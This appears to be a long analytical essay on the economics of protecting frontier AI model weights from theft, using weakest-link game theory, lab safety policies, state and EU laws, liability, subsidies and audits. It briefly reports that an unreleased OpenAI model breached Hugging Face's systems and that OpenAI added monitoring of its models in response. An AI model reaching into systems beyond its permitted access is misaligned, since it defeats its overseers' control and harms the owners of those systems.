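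Kovenock and colleagues tested both models on 96 students at Purdue University. Each game had four targets. Successful defence was worth 200 tokens, and a successful attack was worth 40 or 80. When greater force always won, the attackers mostly chose a single target, as the theory predicts. When luck also affected the outcome, the theory predicts an attack on all four, but attackers chose at most one target more than half the time and all four less than a quarter of the time. This is probably because people find it natural to concentrate their forces when one success is enough. Students playing for tokens are a poor model of an intelligence service, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that every attacker who could gain by trying all the labs will do so.

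### When the ranking stops mattering

For some attackers it hardly matters which lab is the weakest. Suppose a hobbyist's chances of robbing labs A, B and C are 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.05%. The hobbyist is five times as likely to succeed at C as at A, but the any-theft probability is only 0.08%, and further spending against hobbyists would be wasted. At the other extreme, the hypothetical intelligence service with chances of 90%, 92% and 95% has an any-theft probability of 99.96%, and bringing C up to A's standard would only reduce that to 99.92%. The ranking matters most for attackers between these extremes, who can rob some labs but not others.

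In Varian's model, the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the ratio of cost to gain is lower for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the ratio is higher for the defender, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep it there. So defenders can deter attacks on a lab either by making theft more expensive or by making the stolen model worth less, which happens anyway when somebody publishes an equally good model. The model switches sharply between the two outcomes because it makes simple assumptions about costs, and real attackers probably lose interest more gradually.

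Whether all the labs are secure enough is a question about the group, since small risks add up. Twenty labs with a 1% theft probability each have an any-theft probability of 18%. To keep the group's figure at or below T, each of n equally secure labs with independent risks needs a theft probability of at most:

1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

If the public would tolerate a 5% chance of a theft in a year, three labs could each have a theft probability of 1.7%, and ten labs only 0.5% each. Lab A, the best of the three, would use up the allowance by itself. A 5% risk each year comes to 23% over five years if the years are independent.

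## Predicting how much security labs will choose on their own

So far, the theft probabilities for A, B and C have been fixed. In practice, each lab chooses how much to spend on security based on what it would lose from a theft, what protection costs and what it expects the other labs to do. A numerical example helps explain Varian's results on these choices.

### The level each lab prefers

Let x be the amount of effort that goes into a defence, and suppose that the defence holds with probability

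P(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

where e is about 2.718. Varian calls this probability reliability. The first unit of effort raises it from 0 to 0.63, the second to 0.86 and the third to 0.95, so each unit achieves less than the one before. A unit costs 1. A successful defence is worth 20 to A, 10 to B and 2.5 to C. These values are invented so that the results match the security scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 used earlier.

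Suppose a lab's own effort, x, decides the outcome, and the lab values success at v. Its expected payoff is v(1 − e^(−x)) − x. More effort adds to the expected benefit at the rate v·e^(−x) and to the burden at the rate 1, so the lab should add effort until the two rates are equal. This happens at x = ln v, where reliability is 1 − 1/v.

| Lab | Value of success | Preferred effort | Reliability at that effort |
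|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

If a unit of effort cost c instead of 1, the preferred reliability would be 1 − c/v. A lab can therefore prefer weak security because it has little to lose (low v) or because protection is expensive for it (high c).

### Voluntary effort under each rule

Under summation, A provides all the security. A would gain by adding more if the total were below 3.00. B and C contribute nothing because 3.00 is already more than either would provide alone. Reliability is 0.95, and the lab with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines it. The same lab provides all the security under best-shot.

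The weakest-link case has many equilibria. Suppose all three labs make an effort of 0.5. A lab that did more would spend more without raising the minimum. A lab that did less would save money but lower everyone's reliability, and even C values reliability enough to want an effort of 0.92. No lab gains by changing its effort, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds for any common effort from zero up to 0.92, above which C would cut back. Reliability across these equilibria ranges from zero to 0.60.

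The labs could do better by acting together. Raising all three labs' effort by one unit costs 3, and the combined value at stake is 20 + 10 + 2.5, or 32.5. The joint optimum is therefore 1 − 3/32.5, or 0.91. If a successful defence is also worth 100 to people outside the labs, the optimum rises to 1 − 3/132.5, or 0.98.

| Rule | Best voluntary outcome | Best for the three labs together | Best when outsiders count too |
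|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Weakest-link | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The shortfall is much larger under weakest-link because A can't make up for C's low security. Raising security from 0.60 to 0.91 would increase A's payoff from 11.1 to 15.8 and B's from 5.1 to 6.7. But C's payoff would fall from 0.6 to slightly below zero, so C would rather have no security than pay its full share of the cost of the joint optimum. A and B would together gain more than C lost, so they could compensate C through the payments that the next section considers.

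Adding labs can make this worse. If a fourth lab valued success at only 1.25, the best voluntary reliability would drop from 0.60 to 0.20. Varian found the same pattern when costs differ. As more members join, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because the highest cost among them is likely to rise, while a summation system becomes more reliable.

### When identical labs choose enough

One of Varian's results seems to contradict this. If all members of a group are identical, the best voluntary outcome in the weakest-link case is also the joint optimum, however large the group is.

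Suppose that A, B and C all valued success at 10. Each would prefer a reliability of 0.90, which is also the joint optimum (1 − 3/30). Raising the minimum by one unit costs every lab 1 and benefits every lab equally, so the labs agree on when it is worthwhile. No lab can free ride, because cutting its own effort lowers the level for itself too. Under summation, the same three labs would provide only 0.90, although their joint optimum would be 0.97.

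Frontier labs don't meet the conditions for this result. They differ in wealth, in what they would lose from a theft and in what security costs them, and the lab that values security least relative to its cost sets the level for all of them. Outsiders also bear much of the harm. If outsiders valued success at 100 and three identical labs each valued it at 10, the labs would still choose a security level of 0.90, below the optimum of 0.98. Making the labs more alike would therefore remove only part of the shortfall.

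### Moving in turn

The result for identical labs also assumes that they reach the best equilibrium rather than one of the many worse ones. They are more likely to reach it if they choose in turn and see one another's choices. Under weakest-link, A knows that B and C will match its effort up to the levels they prefer. A therefore chooses 0.92, the most that C will match. Varian showed that the best equilibrium is then the only one, and in this example it gives 0.60.

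When efforts add up, moving in turn can reduce security. If A goes first and contributes nothing, B's best response is to provide a reliability of 0.90 alone. A then gets a payoff of 18, compared with about 16 if it had provided 0.95. If C goes first, then B, then A, the first two contribute nothing and A provides the usual 0.95. Varian therefore recommended that the member with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first in this case.

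Labs act at different times, but they can't see much of what their rivals have done, so their situation is closer to one in which they all choose at once.

### Hidden costs

Each lab also knows more about its own security costs than about other labs' costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) adds this uncertainty to the weakest-link model. In its opening example, two countries try to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons from the least guarded source, which is close to the problem of protecting model weights.

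Each player knows its own cost per unit of effort but only the range and likelihood of the others' costs. There are again many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. Even the best equilibrium is inefficient, because nearly every player gives less than it would prefer everyone to give. A player's extra effort is wasted if another player turns out to have high costs and does little.

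In one of their examples, a public good at level G gives each player a benefit of G − G²/2, and a player with cost c would like everyone to contribute 1 − c. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of a cost below c is √c, so low costs are common. With two players, each contributes 1 − √c in the best equilibrium. A player with a cost of 0.25 would like a level of 0.75 but contributes only 0.50. The public good averages 0.33, compared with 0.50 if both players knew each other's costs.

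With three such players, the formula gives zero for everyone. If they knew each other's costs, the average level would be 0.40. The result of exactly zero depends on this particular choice of benefits and costs, but the example shows how fear of one unwilling partner can discourage players who would all gain from doing more.

Barbieri and Malueg found that communication can help. If players can state their exact costs before choosing, there is an equilibrium in which they tell the truth and do as well as they would with full information. If they can only report whether their situation is favourable, telling the truth is not an equilibrium. Labs that exchange general assurances about security may therefore learn little from each other, although exact figures would be more sensitive to share.

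### Experiments with students

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on which equilibrium people reach. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three aggregation rules. Participants' behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when they moved in turn, but they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they chose simultaneously with sealed bids. This fits Varian's result that seeing earlier moves makes coordination easier under the weakest-link rule.

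*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a later experiment in which students in groups of 14 to 16 simultaneously picked whole numbers from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own number. Any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

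In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. After each round they learned the lowest number chosen, and high choices soon became rare. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. But when students played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7.

The students all had the same payoffs, so they were identical in the sense that matters to Varian's theory. The same outcome was best for all of them, but large groups still failed to reach it. One reason is that each player has to be confident that every other player will make a high effort. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 90% with one partner, 73% with three and 21% with fifteen.

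By this reasoning, a handful of frontier labs should have better prospects than a group of 15 students. Labs also deal with each other for years and can talk, which the students in the large groups couldn't do. But the students learned the exact minimum after every round, which labs never do. The students also played for small sums and didn't answer to investors. The experiments are evidence that agreeing on the best outcome doesn't guarantee reaching it, but they can't be used to predict what level a particular group of companies will reach.

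### The private value of weights

A collapse is also less likely among labs because a lab that protects its own weights keeps its trade secrets whatever its rivals do, whereas a student's high number was worthless unless everyone else chose a high one too.

We can illustrate the effect by splitting each lab's value of success into two parts, again with invented figures. One part depends only on whether the lab keeps its own weights, and is 12 for A, 6 for B and 1.5 for C. The other part depends on the lowest effort in the group, because a theft from any lab could bring harm or new rules to all of them. This part is 8 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so the totals are still 20, 10 and 2.5.

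Once A's effort is above the group's minimum, only the first part of its value gives it a reason to do more. A raises its effort until its reliability is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. B stops at 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. C has the lowest effort, so both parts of its value count, and it chooses 0.60 as before.

This is now the only equilibrium. A and B will not drop below C's preferred level whatever they expect the others to do, so C knows that its own effort will set the minimum. The private value of weights has removed all the worse outcomes without improving on the best one, and a thief who goes straight to C still succeeds 40% of the time. (An attacker who tries every lab would also have to get past the extra security at A and B.)

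The example also suggests that voluntary security will fall short against attackers who pose little commercial threat. A company has good commercial reasons to stop a competitor from copying its product or a gang from holding its data to ransom. It has less reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service that would never sell the model to the company's customers. Reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.92 even at A, which has the best security of the three, because A will not pay for a shared benefit that C's weakness cancels.

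### Policies that depend on rivals

If labs reason this way, they should promise some security unconditionally and make the more expensive measures depend on what their rivals do. The policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all contain something like this, though the wording differs.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the weakest-link argument. It calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An earlier Google DeepMind announcement (2025) described security as a collective-action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off.

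The framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for a model that gives serious help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google. These recommendations are for the whole field, but Google can accept less security for its own model if it judges that adequate, for example because other models with similar capabilities are no better protected. Google DeepMind stresses that the field as a whole must adopt level 4.

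Anthropic made a similar change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that earlier versions promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some of these industry-wide recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

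The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for the industry matters for theft. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its name for a set of safeguards it already uses. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious research projects on security but again only recommends SL4.

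An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay its own such model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

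OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models above a "High" capability threshold to have security controls that meet a corresponding standard. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

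| Company | If rivals protect their models well | If rivals protect theirs poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its recommended levels have their full social value | It may accept security that matches similar models |
| Anthropic | It will match or exceed them once models can automate AI research | It keeps its own plan but not its industry-wide recommendations |
| OpenAI | Its ordinary requirements apply | It may adjust its requirements, within limits |

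In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the company argued that international standards would help solve collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

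None of this evidence shows labs all dropping to the lowest level of security. Eleven of the 12 company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include measures to secure model weights. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 version of the framework raised the recommended security for misuse risks to Security Level 2+, even though Google maintained that its recommendations would have limited social value unless everyone followed them. A likely reason is that a company can benefit from protecting its own weights even if it doubts that society will gain much.

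### The cost of falling behind

A simpler explanation for the conditional clauses is that safety measures are expensive and labs fear losing business to rivals that skip them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time, which hurts a company most when being first brings a large advantage. Customers often can't judge how safe an AI system is, so they may not pay more for a safer one, and a company has too little reason to prevent harm to people other than its customers. The paper also acknowledges that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation.

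Competitive pressure can explain why labs choose too little security even without a weakest-link rule. Lab A's extra security may work, but A can't accept the delay it causes if lab C ships its products sooner. Under a weakest-link rule, that extra security is wasted because a thief can go to C instead.

The two effects can also reinforce each other. Suppose each unit of effort costs a lab 1 in spending and another 1 in business lost to its rivals. C's preferred reliability falls from 0.60 to 1 − 2/2.5, or 0.20, which is now the highest level the group can reach voluntarily. The joint optimum is still 0.91, because one lab's lost business is another's gain, and no lab loses business to the others if all three raise their effort together.

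OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to its use of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a heavy burden when computing power is scarce. OpenAI accepted it without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that an embarrassing incident at a lab can outweigh competitive pressure. But this doesn't test the weakest-link theory, because the monitoring addresses what OpenAI's own models do, and protection against that risk is closer to the sum of all labs' efforts than to the effort of the weakest lab.

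The policies partly support both explanations. Google makes a weakest-link argument when it says its measures protect society only if others match them, but it also weighs stronger security against "costs to innovation". Anthropic's reasoning is mostly about competition. The company warns that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its promise to copy a competitor's better safeguard applies only if the cost is comparable or lower. OpenAI's clause could fit either explanation.

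Fear of losing ground to rivals probably explains more of what these policies contain than the weakest-link rule does, since it also covers pauses and other precautions unrelated to which lab thieves target. That rule adds a reason why even a rich lab with no fear of its rivals might not pay for protection against the strongest attackers. It's also convenient for a company to believe that extra precautions would achieve nothing, so its stated reasons deserve some suspicion. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and a separate trust to explicitly approve the risk report when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks others already create.

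A clearer test would be how labs respond when a rival verifiably improves its security. Under a weakest-link rule, an improvement at lab C gives labs A and B a reason to do more, because their extra effort is no longer wasted. In a pure race, the improvement slows C down, and A and B may take the chance to pull further ahead. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors suggests the first response. But the promise takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, and labs publish very little such evidence.

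## Raising the security of the weakest lab

If nobody intervenes, imaginary lab C makes only enough effort to reach a reliability of 0.60. A reliability of 0.91 would be best for the three labs together, and 0.98 if outsiders count too. To raise this lowest level, a regulator can order C to do more, a court can make it pay for the harm it allows, or A and B can bear some of its costs. If C still can't protect a dangerous model, the alternative is to keep it from having one.

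### Who enforces a standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven American schemes that make companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care meet security standards. It then sketches three schemes for AI developers and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

The strictest scheme would need a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would sort labs by how much computation they used to train their models. Labs that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against hostile states and let government teams try to break in. Labs between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have to meet a basic standard and undergo yearly audits, while those below 10²³ would certify themselves. Sample fines run from $100,000 for gaps in paperwork to $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day, for systemic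 failures, capped at around 2% of annual revenue. For repeated or severe violations, the institute could halt a lab's training runs.

The second scheme uses the government's buying power. Federal agencies could use models only from authorised developers, and a model that handles secret intelligence would need protection equivalent to RAND's SL5. In the third, an industry consortium would certify member labs and publish their failures. In the fourth, government and industry would develop voluntary security standards together. The government would also share threat intelligence, test the labs' defences and help vet their staff. The table gives the report's own ratings, which are judgements, not measurements. The last column applies the schemes to lab C.

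| Scheme | Main sanction | Security achieved | Burden on industry | When it reaches lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Fines and suspension of training | High | High | If C is within the country's legal reach |
| Authorisation for federal use | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | If C wants government contracts |
| Industry certification | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity | Medium-low | Low | If C joins |
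| Voluntary cooperation | None | Low | Low | If C accepts the help |

Only the first scheme covers a lab that would rather stay out, and a lab with poor security has the most to lose by joining. If A and B join but C does not, a thief who targets C still has a 40% chance of succeeding. The voluntary schemes also have to keep their requirements modest to attract members. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-run schemes for electricity grids and payment cards depend on powers authorised by government, which no AI consortium has.

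Their best argument for industry leadership is that labs know which measures work. Companies may treat a government standard as a checklist and do the minimum. But under a weakest-link rule, a minimum standard that C meets does more for overall security than an excellent programme at A.

Any scheme needs an outsider to check the lab's security. The American health department at first relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures. The Defense Department let contractors assess their own computer security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic login protections. It now requires many of them to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract. A scheme that let C assess its own security would probably repeat these failures.

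### Laws that already apply

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the newest of the current rules. Its main duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it stops insiders and outsiders from copying the weights of unreleased models.

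New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

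The Act would do little to secure a lab like C, because it sets no minimum level of security. C could comply fully by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out. It could also redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity, which is sensible but makes the plan harder for outsiders to judge. Theft of weights is a reportable incident by itself only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without triggering the 72-hour reporting deadline.

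The Act has a wider geographical reach, covering models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. A foreign lab with customers in the state could therefore have to comply, although New York might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. A foreign lab that stays out of New York has no duties under the Act, and a company with revenue below the threshold does not have to publish a framework, however capable its model.

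California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks the two laws require as identical, so SB 53 has the same gap. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that California allows 15 days for incident reports, and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will add independent compliance audits from the start of 2027. Those audits could show whether a lab kept its commitments, but not whether the commitments were adequate. The state laws are also under threat from a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

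European rules come closer to a real standard. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs it must name the kinds of attacker its defences should stop, including insiders and outside groups that are not states. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are a serious penalty, but only for labs that sell in Europe.

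The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is close to testing whether stealing from a lab would save a thief any time. The American laws have no such exemption, and their thresholds measure the resources used to build a model rather than how useful it would be to a thief. A lab that reaches a dangerous capability with less computing power can therefore fall below the thresholds.

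### Making a careless lab pay

Liability works on the same incentive after harm occurs. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Varian found that strict liability does not work in the weakest-link case.

If A has to compensate C in full whenever a theft occurs, C is equally well off whether or not the defences hold, so it spends nothing on security. This may do no harm under summation, because A can supply all the effort itself. But under weakest-link, C's effort sets the level of security for every lab, and the promise of compensation has reduced that effort to zero.

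A negligence rule avoids this by setting a standard of care. In the three-lab example, a court could set it at the joint optimum, a reliability of 0.91. A lab that meets the standard owes nothing, while one that falls short must pay the others' losses if a theft occurs. If A and B meet the standard and C does not, C risks owing 20 to A and 10 to B, so it does better to meet the standard too. Complying leaves C with a payoff slightly below zero, so it might prefer to stop building such models, which would also remove the weak link.

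Varian noted that a legal standard also gives everyone a focal point, an obvious level to expect of the others. This helps because weakest-link games have many equilibria, including bad ones. The students who drifted down to the lowest number in the coordination experiments had no such standard.

These results assume that a court can identify the careless party and that this party can pay. A victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the attacker used a model stolen from a particular lab and that the lab had been careless. States rarely leave such evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that victims could prove their case for one theft in five and that C could pay only 10 before going bankrupt. Its expected payment for a theft would be 2 instead of 30, and C would then be better off choosing a reliability of only 0.78.

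A catastrophe could cost far more than any lab is worth. Varian also warned that each failure would probably attract many plaintiffs, each seeking as much as possible. Insurance could help with payment, and it would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect C's defences. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. But insurance doesn't help with thefts that nobody can prove.

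Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by penalising poor security before anything goes wrong. An inspector only needs to show that C fell below the standard, not that a particular theft caused a particular harm. New York's Act doesn't let private parties sue over violations, though it leaves other legal claims intact. Liability seems most useful as a supplement to a standard enforced by inspection. Courts could also use that standard instead of having to decide for themselves what level of care to require.

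### Helping the weakest lab

C's low effort hurts A and B, so they have a reason to pay for improvements. Vicary and Sandler (2002) described the choice for weakest-link goods as giving in kind or transferring money. This choice makes a large difference in the three-lab example. The table shows what happens if A helps C, using the same invented values as before. A and B match the lowest level until more effort is no longer worthwhile for them.

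| What A does | Cost of the help | Lowest reliability | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Gives C cash without conditions | 2.3 | 0.60 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Does all of C's security work | 2.3 | 0.90 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Pays three-quarters of C's security costs | 1.7 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

The cash doesn't improve security because C already has as much as it wants and spends the gift on something else. This result depends on the model's assumption that C wouldn't want more security if it were richer. If C were too poor to pay for the security it wanted, cash would help. Doing the work for C raises reliability to 0.90, but C then stops making any effort, so A has to replace that effort as well as add to it. Sharing the cost works best for A because C still pays for a quarter of each unit and so has a reason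 to keep contributing.

Much of the practical help on offer is in kind. Brundage proposed public funding for well-documented software that lets staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights, with worked examples for common combinations of models and chips. Less wealthy developers could adapt these instead of starting from scratch. He also called for investment in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. According to Brundage, experts consider it a key part of protecting weights, but current versions can't handle the largest models in everyday use.

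Mitch and colleagues looked for similar gaps in official standards by comparing 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. Several measures had no detailed counterpart, including software that monitors how programs interact with the weights. They suggest that public agencies help to build and test prototypes, since a design needs trials before it can become a standard. Published designs for SL5 data centres are a similar kind of help. C can't divert them to another purpose, but it still has to pay to implement them.

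Government services go further because they include people. American security agencies already test the defences of military contractors free of charge, and Mitch and colleagues propose offering AI labs the same tests. They also propose offering labs background checks like those the government runs on transport workers. An intelligence agency can tell C which foreign groups are trying to get in, although some people interviewed for the RAND report complained that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on.

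One objection is that help rewards a careless competitor. In the example, A's payments leave C better off by 1.1, which C could spend on training a better model. C might also neglect its security in the hope of a subsidy. A gains 2.9, but it may still refuse to help if it cares mainly about staying ahead of its rivals. B gains 1.6 without paying anything, so A and B may each wait for the other to pay.

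A levy on the whole industry would avoid some of these problems. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of its oversight office, and a government could finance security services in the same way. The government could make the help depend on C's own spending and provide it as services that C can't resell or turn into computing power.

Help can also reach foreign labs that a country's own laws do not cover. Brundage pointed out that countries with advanced controls on nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs, and that the United States and Russia worked closely to secure weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. Rivals can therefore cooperate against theft by third parties. Cooperation is harder with AI labs, because better security at a foreign lab also keeps out the helper's own spies, and the stronger lab would have to reveal some of its methods. Advice on stopping criminals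 is easier to share than defences designed to stop a state.

### Agreements and how to check them

Labs could also agree on a common level of security, the kind of arrangement Caparrós and Finus (2020) studied for public goods under the weakest-link rule. If all the labs were identical, they would want the same level and would only need to trust one another to provide it. If the labs are unequal, at least one has to accept more security than it wants.

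Suppose A, B and C agree on their joint optimum of 0.91. The table compares each lab's payoff under this agreement with its payoff if it left and the other two made the best agreement they could.

| Lab | No agreement | Agreement without payments | Walks out while the others agree | Agreement with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.08 | 15.77 | 14.97 | 15.07 |
| B | 5.08 | 6.69 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
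| C | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Without payments, C leaves the agreement, and A and B cannot raise the lowest level by themselves. To keep C in, A must pay it slightly more than 0.70. (B needs a tiny payment too, because it would rather stop at 0.90.) If A left instead, B would still find it worthwhile to pay C for a reliability of 0.84, and A would get most of the benefit without paying. So after the payments, staying in the agreement is worth only about 0.10 more to A than leaving it.

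So an agreement among three unequal labs can hold, but a modest cost of negotiating or monitoring it would break it. This result depends on the invented values. A government could strengthen the agreement by fining labs that leave. An agreement among only the careful labs would be easy to reach, but it would do almost nothing to stop a thief who targets the weakest lab.

The payments also make sense only if A can tell whether C does what it agreed to do. Brundage and colleagues say independent auditors should examine the risk of model theft, among others, and should assess a company's hardware, software and management together. Such an audit suits an agreement better than a test of one system, because C could secure the system it expects an inspector to visit and leave a copy of the weights on a less secure one. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when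 the assumptions behind them stop being true, and want new reviews after a major release or serious incident.

An auditor paid by C may be reluctant to fail it. Proposed safeguards include standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and labs. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one does for the accountants of American public companies. Even with these safeguards, C could deceive a diligent auditor using today's methods. Secrets from several labs can also leak through the auditor, as METR's near misses showed. An agreement may therefore need to start with measures that are easy to inspect, such as how many people can reach the weights and whether any copies sit outside the approved data centres.

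### Keeping dangerous models out of insecure labs

If C can't or won't reach the required level, removing it from the set of capable labs works better than improving it. In the earlier example, lowering C's theft probability to 10% cut a persistent attacker's chance of stealing from at least one lab from 48.7% to 23.1%. If C had no model worth stealing, the chance would be 14.5%.

The power to suspend training in RAND's strictest scheme could have this effect. A regulator would require C to pass an inspection before it starts training a model likely to have a dangerous capability. Stopping C would mean losing whatever it would have contributed, including cheaper products, useful research, and competition for A and B. The two stronger labs would have an incentive to argue for a standard that C could not afford.

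Milder versions would let C stay in business. C could leave material on dangerous subjects, such as pathogen design, out of its training data, though its model may acquire some of the same skill in other ways. C could also store the weights with a more secure host and give its staff and customers remote access to the model. This raises C's security to the host's level only if no other copy exists. If several labs choose the same host, their weights also become more likely to be stolen together.

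The main weakness of any such rule is timing, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, when the weights already exist. A regulator has to rely on forecasts based on computing power and earlier models, so it will sometimes stop a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Foreign labs are again the hardest to reach. A government could refuse them access to its market or to advanced chips, but a lab with enough chips of its own might train its model anyway.

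### The price of strict security

All these remedies would make a lab work more slowly, which Brundage considered a bigger drawback than the expense of equipment and staff. If fewer employees can access the weights, some who lose access can no longer contribute to a project, and if teams keep their methods from each other, fewer people notice a mistake. He thought a measure would be untenable if it slowed a company's research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. He also ruled out requiring security clearances for everyone involved in frontier work at American companies, because many essential staff are not citizens.

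Strict security may hinder safety research more than most other research. Much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available, such as retraining it to see how its behaviour changes, or recording its internal activity to find out how it reaches an answer. Retraining needs wide access to the model, and recording can produce large amounts of data that a strict system would not let out of the data centre. Researchers outside the lab would find it even harder to get access. A security rule meant to prevent one kind of catastrophe could therefore delay work on preventing another. Without the rule, however, a model could be stolen and reach people who would do no safety research.

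How much a security rule burdens a lab depends on what the rule protects. Brundage argued that almost all uses of a model, even by a company's own researchers, need no direct access to its weights. A lab can restrict copying of the weights while still letting staff send the model questions and run approved experiments. He also imagined a setting for each model that trades convenience for security, so that a lab could impose the most disruptive controls on its few most sensitive systems. Guarding every research idea as closely as the weights would slow research far more than guarding the weights alone.

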